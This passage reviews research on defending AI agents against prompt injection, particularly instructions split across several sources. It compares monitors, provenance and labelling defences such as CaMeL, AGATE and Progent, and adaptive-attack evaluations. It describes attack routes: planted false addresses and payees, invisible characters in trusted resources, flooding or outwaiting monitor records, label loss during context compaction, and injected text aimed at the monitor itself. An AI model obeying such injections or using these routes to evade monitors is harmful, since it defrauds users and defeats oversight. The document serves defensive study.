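This comparison is somewhat unfair to ARGUS, which can't evaluate final messages and so let them all through. On tool calls alone, with Claude Sonnet 5, ARGUS blocked 75% and 78% of the harmful actions on the two agents, but it still blocked far more of the harmless actions than PAA did.

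PAA's third stage is important because an auditor that blocked every action influenced by text an attacker could have written would have stopped 84% to 100% of the actions it should have allowed. Agents need outside text to do their work, so its influence on an action is only weak evidence of an attack.

Even PAA's low error rates add up over a run. With Claude Sonnet 5, it interrupted 5% to 7% of the harmless runs that included an outside action or lasting change, and withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of all harmless runs. With GPT-5.5, the interruption rate was 11% to 16% and the withholding rate was 21% to 38%.

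The attackers also had no chance to adapt to the auditor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a planted claim can get past PAA if it looks like ordinary data and nothing else in the run contradicts it. A split instruction made of plausible facts might meet both conditions. PAA can read whatever memory the agent loads at the start of a run, so it could read a piece saved there in an earlier session, but not the rest of that session.

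### Reading the log of a finished run

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a much smaller monitor that processes an agent's log. The monitor converts each step into an embedding and adds four numbers about the addresses in the agent's action, which mainly indicate whether any address is outside the user's known contacts and domains. A network with fewer than two million parameters then processes all the steps together. It predicts whether an injection took control of the run and labels each step as harmless, the injection's point of entry, an action that serves the attacker, or an injection that the agent resisted.

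The researchers trained and tested DriftNet on AgentDrift, their collection of 12,536 synthetic runs. On 1,722 test runs, it had an F1 score of 98.3 out of 100. The most relevant cases for this question are delayed executions, in which the agent reads an injection, does some ordinary work and then obeys the injection. DriftNet caught 93.2% of these, while a simple classifier that relied on surface features, such as suspicious words and outside addresses, caught 17.1%.

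DriftNet wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary harmless runs and 2.9% of harmless runs designed to resemble attacks. It flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an injection. It missed 12 attacks, eight of which were delayed executions. In nine of the 12, the step labelled as the injection contained no readable instruction, so flaws in the dataset may partly explain the misses.

These results may not carry over to real agents. One language model generated every run, and the runs have only three to 11 steps. Many runs could also be classified from the invented people and companies alone. A lookup table using only those identities was right for 86.9% of runs, compared with 55% for always choosing the more common answer. Pinjari and Saint-Germain didn't test attackers who knew about the detector. Each injection also entered at a single step, so the results show that DriftNet can link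 an instruction to a later action, but not that it can link several pieces of a split instruction.

DriftNet reads complete logs, so it helps an operator find and undo damage but doesn't prevent it. The researchers suggest running it on a log as it grows to catch attacks in progress, but they haven't tested this.

### Evidence scattered over many accounts

A monitor that reads one run at a time can't connect pieces in different runs. The best-known real case is an espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

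Brown and colleagues built a monitor that looks for such connections as requests arrive:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the current conversation and rates how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model converts the conversation into an embedding, so that conversations about similar things have similar numbers.
3. **Cluster.** The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters of similar conversations. It adds the conversation to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without exact duplicates.
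4. **Escalate.** If the current request is fairly suspicious, or if its cluster has gathered enough suspicious conversations from other sessions, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious related ones. It then allows or refuses the request.

Clustering saves time because the system compares each request with each cluster instead of every earlier conversation. If 100,000 earlier conversations form 500 clusters, it makes 500 comparisons instead of 100,000.

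The researchers tested the monitor on hacking tasks that they had divided among accounts and mixed with harmless conversations, mostly about programming. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests:

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
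| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is useful but moderate, partly because the standard monitor already caught more than half of the attacks. As in the single-conversation tests, many of the pieces must have looked suspicious on their own.

Linking accounts also led to earlier detection. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a looser setting of the account-linking monitor caught 85% of attacks, while the standard monitor caught 68.3%. On the paper's measure of slow detections, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before a refusal with account linking and 37.2 with the standard monitor. To catch 85% of attacks, the standard monitor would have had to refuse 9.01% of harmless conversations instead of 4.30%.

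The monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests, so ordinary users would rarely notice it. Only the few requests that reached the last step had to wait for a language model to read the related conversations.

Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly because its two traffic levels have different refusal rates, but it does suggest that attacks become harder for both monitors to find. A large service would normally face a much lower rate of attack, probably, than even one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones.

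Six testers also spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the final check, so the monitor now considers several related clusters together. The system was also good at catching people who repeatedly tried variants of the same jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training. When testers planted text meant to mislead the final language model, it caught 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%. It missed the other 18%, so a monitor that reads attackers' text can itself be a target of prompt injection.

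This monitor guards against users who misuse an agent, but similar clustering might help against planted instructions. If an outsider puts the pieces on a public web page, many users' agents may read them, and the agents' logs would look alike. A piece sent to only one person would leave no such pattern. Nobody has published a test of either case.

Giving a monitor more history may not be enough to catch a split task. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that just received more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked suspicious connections as they built up caught it.

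### How false alarms grow with linked history

Attacks are far more common in these tests than in real use. In AgentDrift, 44% of the runs contain a successful attack. DriftNet wrongly flagged 14 of the 947 test runs without a successful attack, or about 1.5%. If a service handled a million runs a day and ten were attacks, DriftNet would at that rate raise nearly 15,000 false alarms a day to catch about ten attacks.

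Linking more history can make this worse, because every comparison is another chance for a coincidence. Consider an invented monitor that compares each new text with a number of earlier ones. It wrongly links one harmless pair in 10,000, and its errors are independent. The service receives a million texts a day, ten of which complete a split attack, and the monitor catches nine of the ten:

| Earlier texts compared with each new one | Chance of a false alarm on a harmless text | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
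|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 1 in 10,600 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 632,000 | 1 in 70,000 |

At most, a longer history might help the monitor catch the tenth attack. To compare each text with 1,000 earlier ones and still keep false alarms to 1,000 a day, the monitor would have to wrongly link no more than one harmless pair in a million.

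Brown and colleagues' design limits this problem by grouping similar conversations and triggering a review only when a group contains several suspicious ones. Even so, their testers found that an early version kept ambiguous examples for too long, which caused many false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and shows the language model only the most suspicious examples.

### Storage, privacy and attackers who wait

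Storing text is fairly cheap. A service that handles a million conversations a day, averaging 80 kilobytes (roughly 20,000 tokens) each, would accumulate 2.4 terabytes of text in 30 days. Searching and reading that text costs much more. Brown and colleagues' monitor uses memory in proportion to the number of clusters, so an operator eventually has to merge or delete some. An attacker might exploit this by flooding the monitor with unrelated material, much as attackers could fill a network detector's memory with fragments.

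Privacy may limit the record more than storage does. A monitor can find related conversations from embeddings alone, but in the last step a language model has to read the text itself. Many companies have contracts that forbid an AI provider from keeping their data.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, it required 30 days' retention of all prompts and replies. The research firm Forrester noted in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers couldn't opt out. Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic dropped the requirement under pressure from business customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The month before that, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a system to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts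 and outputs. A monitor that keeps no text could still check each conversation as it happens, but it would have trouble comparing the wording with that of a conversation from last week.

Any time limit on a monitor's records also gives an attacker a reason to wait. Suppose the monitor deletes its records after 30 days, but the agent's memory has no time limit. If the agent saves one piece of an instruction and the other arrives 40 days later, the agent can combine them, but the monitor no longer has a record of how the first piece arrived. Network detectors had the same problem when they discarded fragments sooner than the destination did. None of the evaluations described here measured how well an attack works after the monitor's records have expired.

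Keeping every record for longer would catch more of these attacks, but it would also reduce privacy and cause more false alarms. The monitor could instead keep its record of a text only while the agent keeps anything derived from that text. It could then delete most records quickly, but the agent would have to track where each of its memories came from.

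## What protects an agent when every piece passes the filter?

If every piece passes the filter, the system can still protect the agent by limiting the actions that outside text can cause. Provenance defences do this by checking who authorized an action and where its data came from, so they don't have to recognize any piece as an attack. CaMeL, the best known, held attack success to 1.8% or less in a test where the attacker adapted to the defence. But agents using it completed only 26% to 53% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 63% to 90% without it. Other designs reduce task completion less, but their checks cover less. Published tests of these defences haven't isolated the effect of splitting an instruction.

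### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL is a 2025 design from Google DeepMind. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one language model plans the task and another reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design and give a sample plan for messaging Bob about a meeting when Bob's address appears only in a shared channel. CaMeL handles it as follows:

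1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message. The planning model never reads the channel, so nothing in the channel can add a step.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return the requested kind of value, here an email address.
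4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, stating where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call. Each policy is a small Python function.

The first three steps are not enough. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that an attacker can do damage through an extracted value even if the agent follows the plan exactly. If someone plants a false address for Bob, the unchanged program will send the message to that address.

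*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms this with machine-checked proofs about small example plans. Separating the two models stops injected tool calls, but not injected content in a value that the plan uses. Once the interpreter also labels data as private or public, the example plan never leaks the user's private notes, even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model.

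### Two sources, one action

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a courier for Tuesday. The street of the collection address is in one shared document and the house number is in another, and outsiders can edit both documents. The operator's policy requires the collection address to come from the user.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL that checks a plan before it runs, uses four labels. From most to least trusted, they are fixed text in the program, the user's input, untrusted tool output, and output from the quarantined model. A value made from other values takes the least trusted label among them:

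| Value | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | The user's request | User |
| Street | Quarantined model, reading document 1 | Quarantined |
| House number | Quarantined model, reading document 2 | Quarantined |
| Full address | Street and house number joined | Quarantined |

The policy denies the booking because the full address has the wrong label. A filter would have correctly passed both documents, since a street name and a house number are each harmless on their own.

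The number of pieces makes no difference. If the labels have the numbers 0 to 3, with 3 the least trusted, then the label L of a value assembled from K pieces is

L(assembled value) = max(L(x₁), L(x₂), …, L(x_K)).

Because adding another piece can't lower a maximum, the policy would still deny the booking if an attacker spread the address over ten documents or mixed in text from a trusted source. The check works if any piece is labeled untrusted, even when no piece looks suspicious enough for a one-piece filter to catch. The interpreter also joins the pieces itself, so it can track which ones went into the address without searching 50 tool outputs for a matching set. The check comes after reassembly, as in host-based network inspection. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such agents, labels also follow values, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is still untrusted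 when it reaches the check before sending.

The policy would also deny the booking if both documents were correct. The operator then has to loosen the policy or let the user approve the address.

Labels on values also miss some kinds of influence. If a program sends a message only when a document contains the word "urgent", the document affects whether the message is sent, even though the message contains none of its text. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks of this general kind against its own system. Denied calls can leak information too. In one of the machine-checked examples, an attacker who could see the arguments of denied calls learned something about the private notes. Showing only the name of the denied tool was safe.

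CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they can miss harm that comes from the order of several permitted calls. CaMeLoT can enforce rules about the whole program, such as requiring the agent to confirm an alert before it disconnects a computer. It has to approximate what loops will do, so it may reject some safe programs.

### How AGATE follows data across operations

CaMeL requires the developer to run the agent's tasks through its interpreter. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) instead adds a gate to existing agent software, just before a tool call takes effect. It is designed for attacks made up of ordinary operations. In the paper's example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a public internet record. Reading the file and writing the record are both routine, but the value is a secret credential.

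AGATE keeps three kinds of record:

- **Permissions.** These come from the operator's settings or from approvals through the agent software. By default, an approval covers one exact call for 30 minutes and up to three uses. A sentence in a document claiming that the user has approved something has no effect.
- **Sources.** When the agent reads a file, web page or tool output, AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches of the text, along with their origin. If a later call would carry data across a protected boundary, AGATE searches the call for those stretches and denies it if the policy forbids that source from reaching that destination.
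- **Effects.** AGATE remembers which targets the agent has already acted on and asks for approval again if the agent repeats an action, even with different content.

Ordinary software makes all these decisions. AGATE also holds changes to protected memory files as drafts until the operator approves them, which makes it harder for an attacker to leave a piece there for a later session.

The source check is weaker than CaMeL's labels. CaMeL's interpreter keeps a label attached to a value through every step, but AGATE has to recognize the text again after the agent has processed it, and it can fail to do so if the agent has reworded the text. In one test with a simulated tool, AGATE denied a call to permanently delete emails, but the agent rewrote the arguments and the next call went through. An agent that joined several pieces in its own words might get past the check in the same way. Zhang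 and colleagues want AGATE to reach the same verdict however an attacker splits an attack, but they say their experiments don't establish that it does.

Their corpus has 153 attack records: 76 from incidents and studies, 49 that test ways of delivering an attack, and 28 that fill gaps in coverage. They used it mainly to study agents without AGATE and report no overall blocking rate. These unprotected agents carried out 26% of attacks and refused 52% when the text made the attack apparent. They carried out 44% and refused 17% when the wording was routine. The two sets contained different scenarios, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

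The results with AGATE switched on come from 12 business scenarios, such as refunds and mailbox maintenance. AGATE issued 28 denials when the operator had broadly permitted 22 tools, 21 denials when each scenario had a minimal list of permitted tools, and 19 when no tools were permitted. One attack can cause several denials, so these counts don't give a blocking rate. In earlier runs on a platform where AGATE could block calls, the expected tool call went through in two of the 12 scenarios. One was the email deletion, and the other was a legitimate message. On a platform where AGATE could only record calls, the expected call went through in all 12, but the platforms also differed in other ways.

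False blocks look like a serious problem. AGATE denied at least one call in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, with eight denials in all. Five occurred because the agent had legitimately reused text from a file, and two because AGATE mistakenly matched file names. The eighth correctly enforced the operator's rule. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the tasks failed as a result.

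### Rules that depend on the request

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its own steps instead of following a fixed plan, but sets a rule for each sensitive field, such as the recipient of a payment. A language model sets these rules before the task begins, reading only trusted input, mainly the user's request. If the user asks the agent to send a summary back to Lily, the rule for the recipient can accept an address from Lily's authenticated emails but not from a web page.

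For fields with this kind of rule, the value must appear whole in one accepted source, so an attacker can't build an acceptable address from pieces, even if some of them come from accepted sources. However, ROPE also rejects a correct value that the agent worked out from two trusted documents. Some fields, such as the body of an email, may have no restriction.

ROPE reduces task completion less than CaMeL does on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often force an agent to change its plan. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 37% of harmless tasks, compared with 47% without it, and attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time. With CaMeL, which needs extensive policies for each setting, the agent completed no tasks. ROPE also stopped a set of attacks that spread their goal over several steps. These attacks resemble split instructions but aren't the same, because a split instruction spreads its text over several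 sources.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks each proposed call into its effects, such as what it does, which resource it affects, and whether the change lasts, and compares them with what the user's request authorizes. It also traces protected data by matching text, though Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing and fragmentation can defeat this tracing. In a comparison of 1,167 cases, the effect check provided most of the protection. An adaptive search achieved none of 30 unauthorized goals, but with so few attempts the true success rate could be almost 10%.

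### When the attacker adapts

Designers of such defences have mostly reported results against fixed sets of attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues argued in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that those results don't justify much confidence. Twelve earlier defences, mostly filters, special prompts and specially trained models, had also looked strong on fixed tests, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

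They then tested Progent, which turns the user's request into rules about permitted tools and arguments. Ordinary software enforces the rules, but a language model writes and updates them, so the researchers aimed an adaptive attack at that model. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. Under attack, the agent completed 45% of its tasks without a defence and about 26% with Progent.

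This is limited evidence that Progent can withstand an adaptive attacker. The researchers tried one attack template on eight user tasks from each of three groups, and in one group no attack worked even without a defence. They suspect that disguising the injection also made it less persuasive to the agent. They also work for a company that builds its own products on this kind of defence.

Progent and CaMeL had already addressed part of the criticism. Progent tested its own defense against adaptive attacks, which succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, and CaMeL disclosed the leaks it found in its own system.

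A broader test appeared the same month. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a language model revise each injection over six rounds, using only the number of times earlier versions had succeeded. They tested ten defences on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. These are some of the results with GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier scored each sentence separately, while DRIFT checks the agent's calls against a plan made from the user's request:

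| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success, fixed attack | Attack success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 59% | 52% |
| PIGuard | 44% | 0% | 28% |
| Protect AI | 47% | 7% | 15% |
| DRIFT | 49% | 3% | 6% |
| Progent | 63% | 8% | 8% |
| ROPE | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| CaMeL | 26% | 0% | 0% |

One attack got past PIGuard with a bill that listed the attacker's account as the payee. Every sentence passed the filter, and the agent worked out the payment from the whole bill. This comes close to a split instruction within one document, although the search had optimized the wording, not the splitting.

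On each of the five models tested, at most 1.8% of attacks got past CaMeL, all of them in the travel tasks. The attacker didn't know which defence was in place, so one who did might succeed more often. ROPE's result also needs some caution because four of the six researchers helped design ROPE.

### The price of each defence

The 40 cases on which Chang and colleagues compared defences also show what each defence costs. A language model made them by rewriting AgentDojo workplace tasks and their attacks so that each injection depended on a condition, concerned the same topic as the user's task, and changed only the content of the agent's work, not its choice of tools. None of the original attacks worked on GPT-5.6-Luna, even without a defence, but seven of the rewritten ones did:

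| Defence | Attack success, GPT-5.6-Luna | Attack success, Llama 3.3 70B | Tasks completed under attack, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 25% | 35% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| MELON | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| DeBERTa detector | 7.5% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 5% | 35% |

GPT-5.6-Luna had completed all the original tasks under attack without a defence. On the rewritten cases, it completed 27.5% with CaMeL, 40% with the DeBERTa detector (a small classifier) and 90% with PromptArmor. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern, completing 70% of the rewritten tasks without a defence, 32.5% with CaMeL and 75% with PromptArmor.

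On GPT-5.6-Luna, attacks succeeded in one of 40 cases with CaMeL and three of 40 with PromptArmor, so the large differences in task completion are more informative than this small gap. MELON runs the agent again with the user's task hidden and looks for tool calls that appear both times. An injection that depends on the user's request may do nothing in the second run, which might explain why MELON didn't help GPT-5.6-Luna.

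None of these cases used a split instruction, so they show the drawbacks of each defence but not how well it works against splitting. PromptArmor seems to offer the best trade-off here, but only against injections it can recognize.

### What the checks can't prevent

Provenance checks depend on correct labels. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a system trusts all internal email, so an attacker inside the organization can get past its restrictions. In one documented attack they reviewed, a researcher used invisible characters to hide instructions in an instruction set that the user had installed as a trusted resource. Users can also paste an outsider's text into their own requests. Under the maximum rule, an attacker with a split instruction would have to get every piece into a trusted source, which is harder than compromising one.

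False content can also do harm through a permitted action. If a user asks for a summary of an invoice, an attacker could make the agent report a total of $50 instead of $500 without any forbidden tool call. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's goals explicitly exclude such harms. Several documents could each contribute one false detail to a summary, and a check on tool calls would not block it.

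Labels can disappear when software shortens a long conversation. Many agents replace earlier messages with a summary written by a language model, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the software put the summary in the position of a user message. Progent takes the user's request from that position, so text from a document, carried into the summary, could influence what Progent permits.

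Fei and colleagues tested this with a user who had already given the correct account for a payment. A planted notice listed a different account as plain data, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent's rules allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another when they were based on the summary, and in none when they were based on the user's own words. The researchers had changed Progent to write new rules for each request because agents completed only 12% of later tasks under the first rules, compared with 68% after the change.

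Better summaries can't fully solve this. The summarizing models usually marked injected instructions as suspicious but rarely marked false data. Fei and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between forged and genuine records limits how well a system that reads only text can tell them apart. Hu and Wang applied the same limit to one-piece filters. A summary might also join the pieces of a split instruction and present the result as the user's words, though the tests didn't cover this.

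The proposed remedy is to store the user's messages unchanged, with a cryptographic code that proves where they came from. Progent reads only those messages, while the agent still reads the summary. In 40 attacked runs, no attacker's action succeeded. If the user leaves an account number to be filled in from a document, the remedy can't verify that the number is genuine.

The loss of usefulness is greatest when a user delegates the decision itself, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. In the AutoDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard let through 54% of adaptive attacks on such tasks, compared with 17% when the user had specified everything. Progent and DRIFT did much better, partly because they often permitted only tools that read data, but an agent limited to those tools can't complete a task that requires it to change anything. Asking the user to approve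 each action would restore some usefulness, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that people tire of approving requests and that attackers can target their judgment too.
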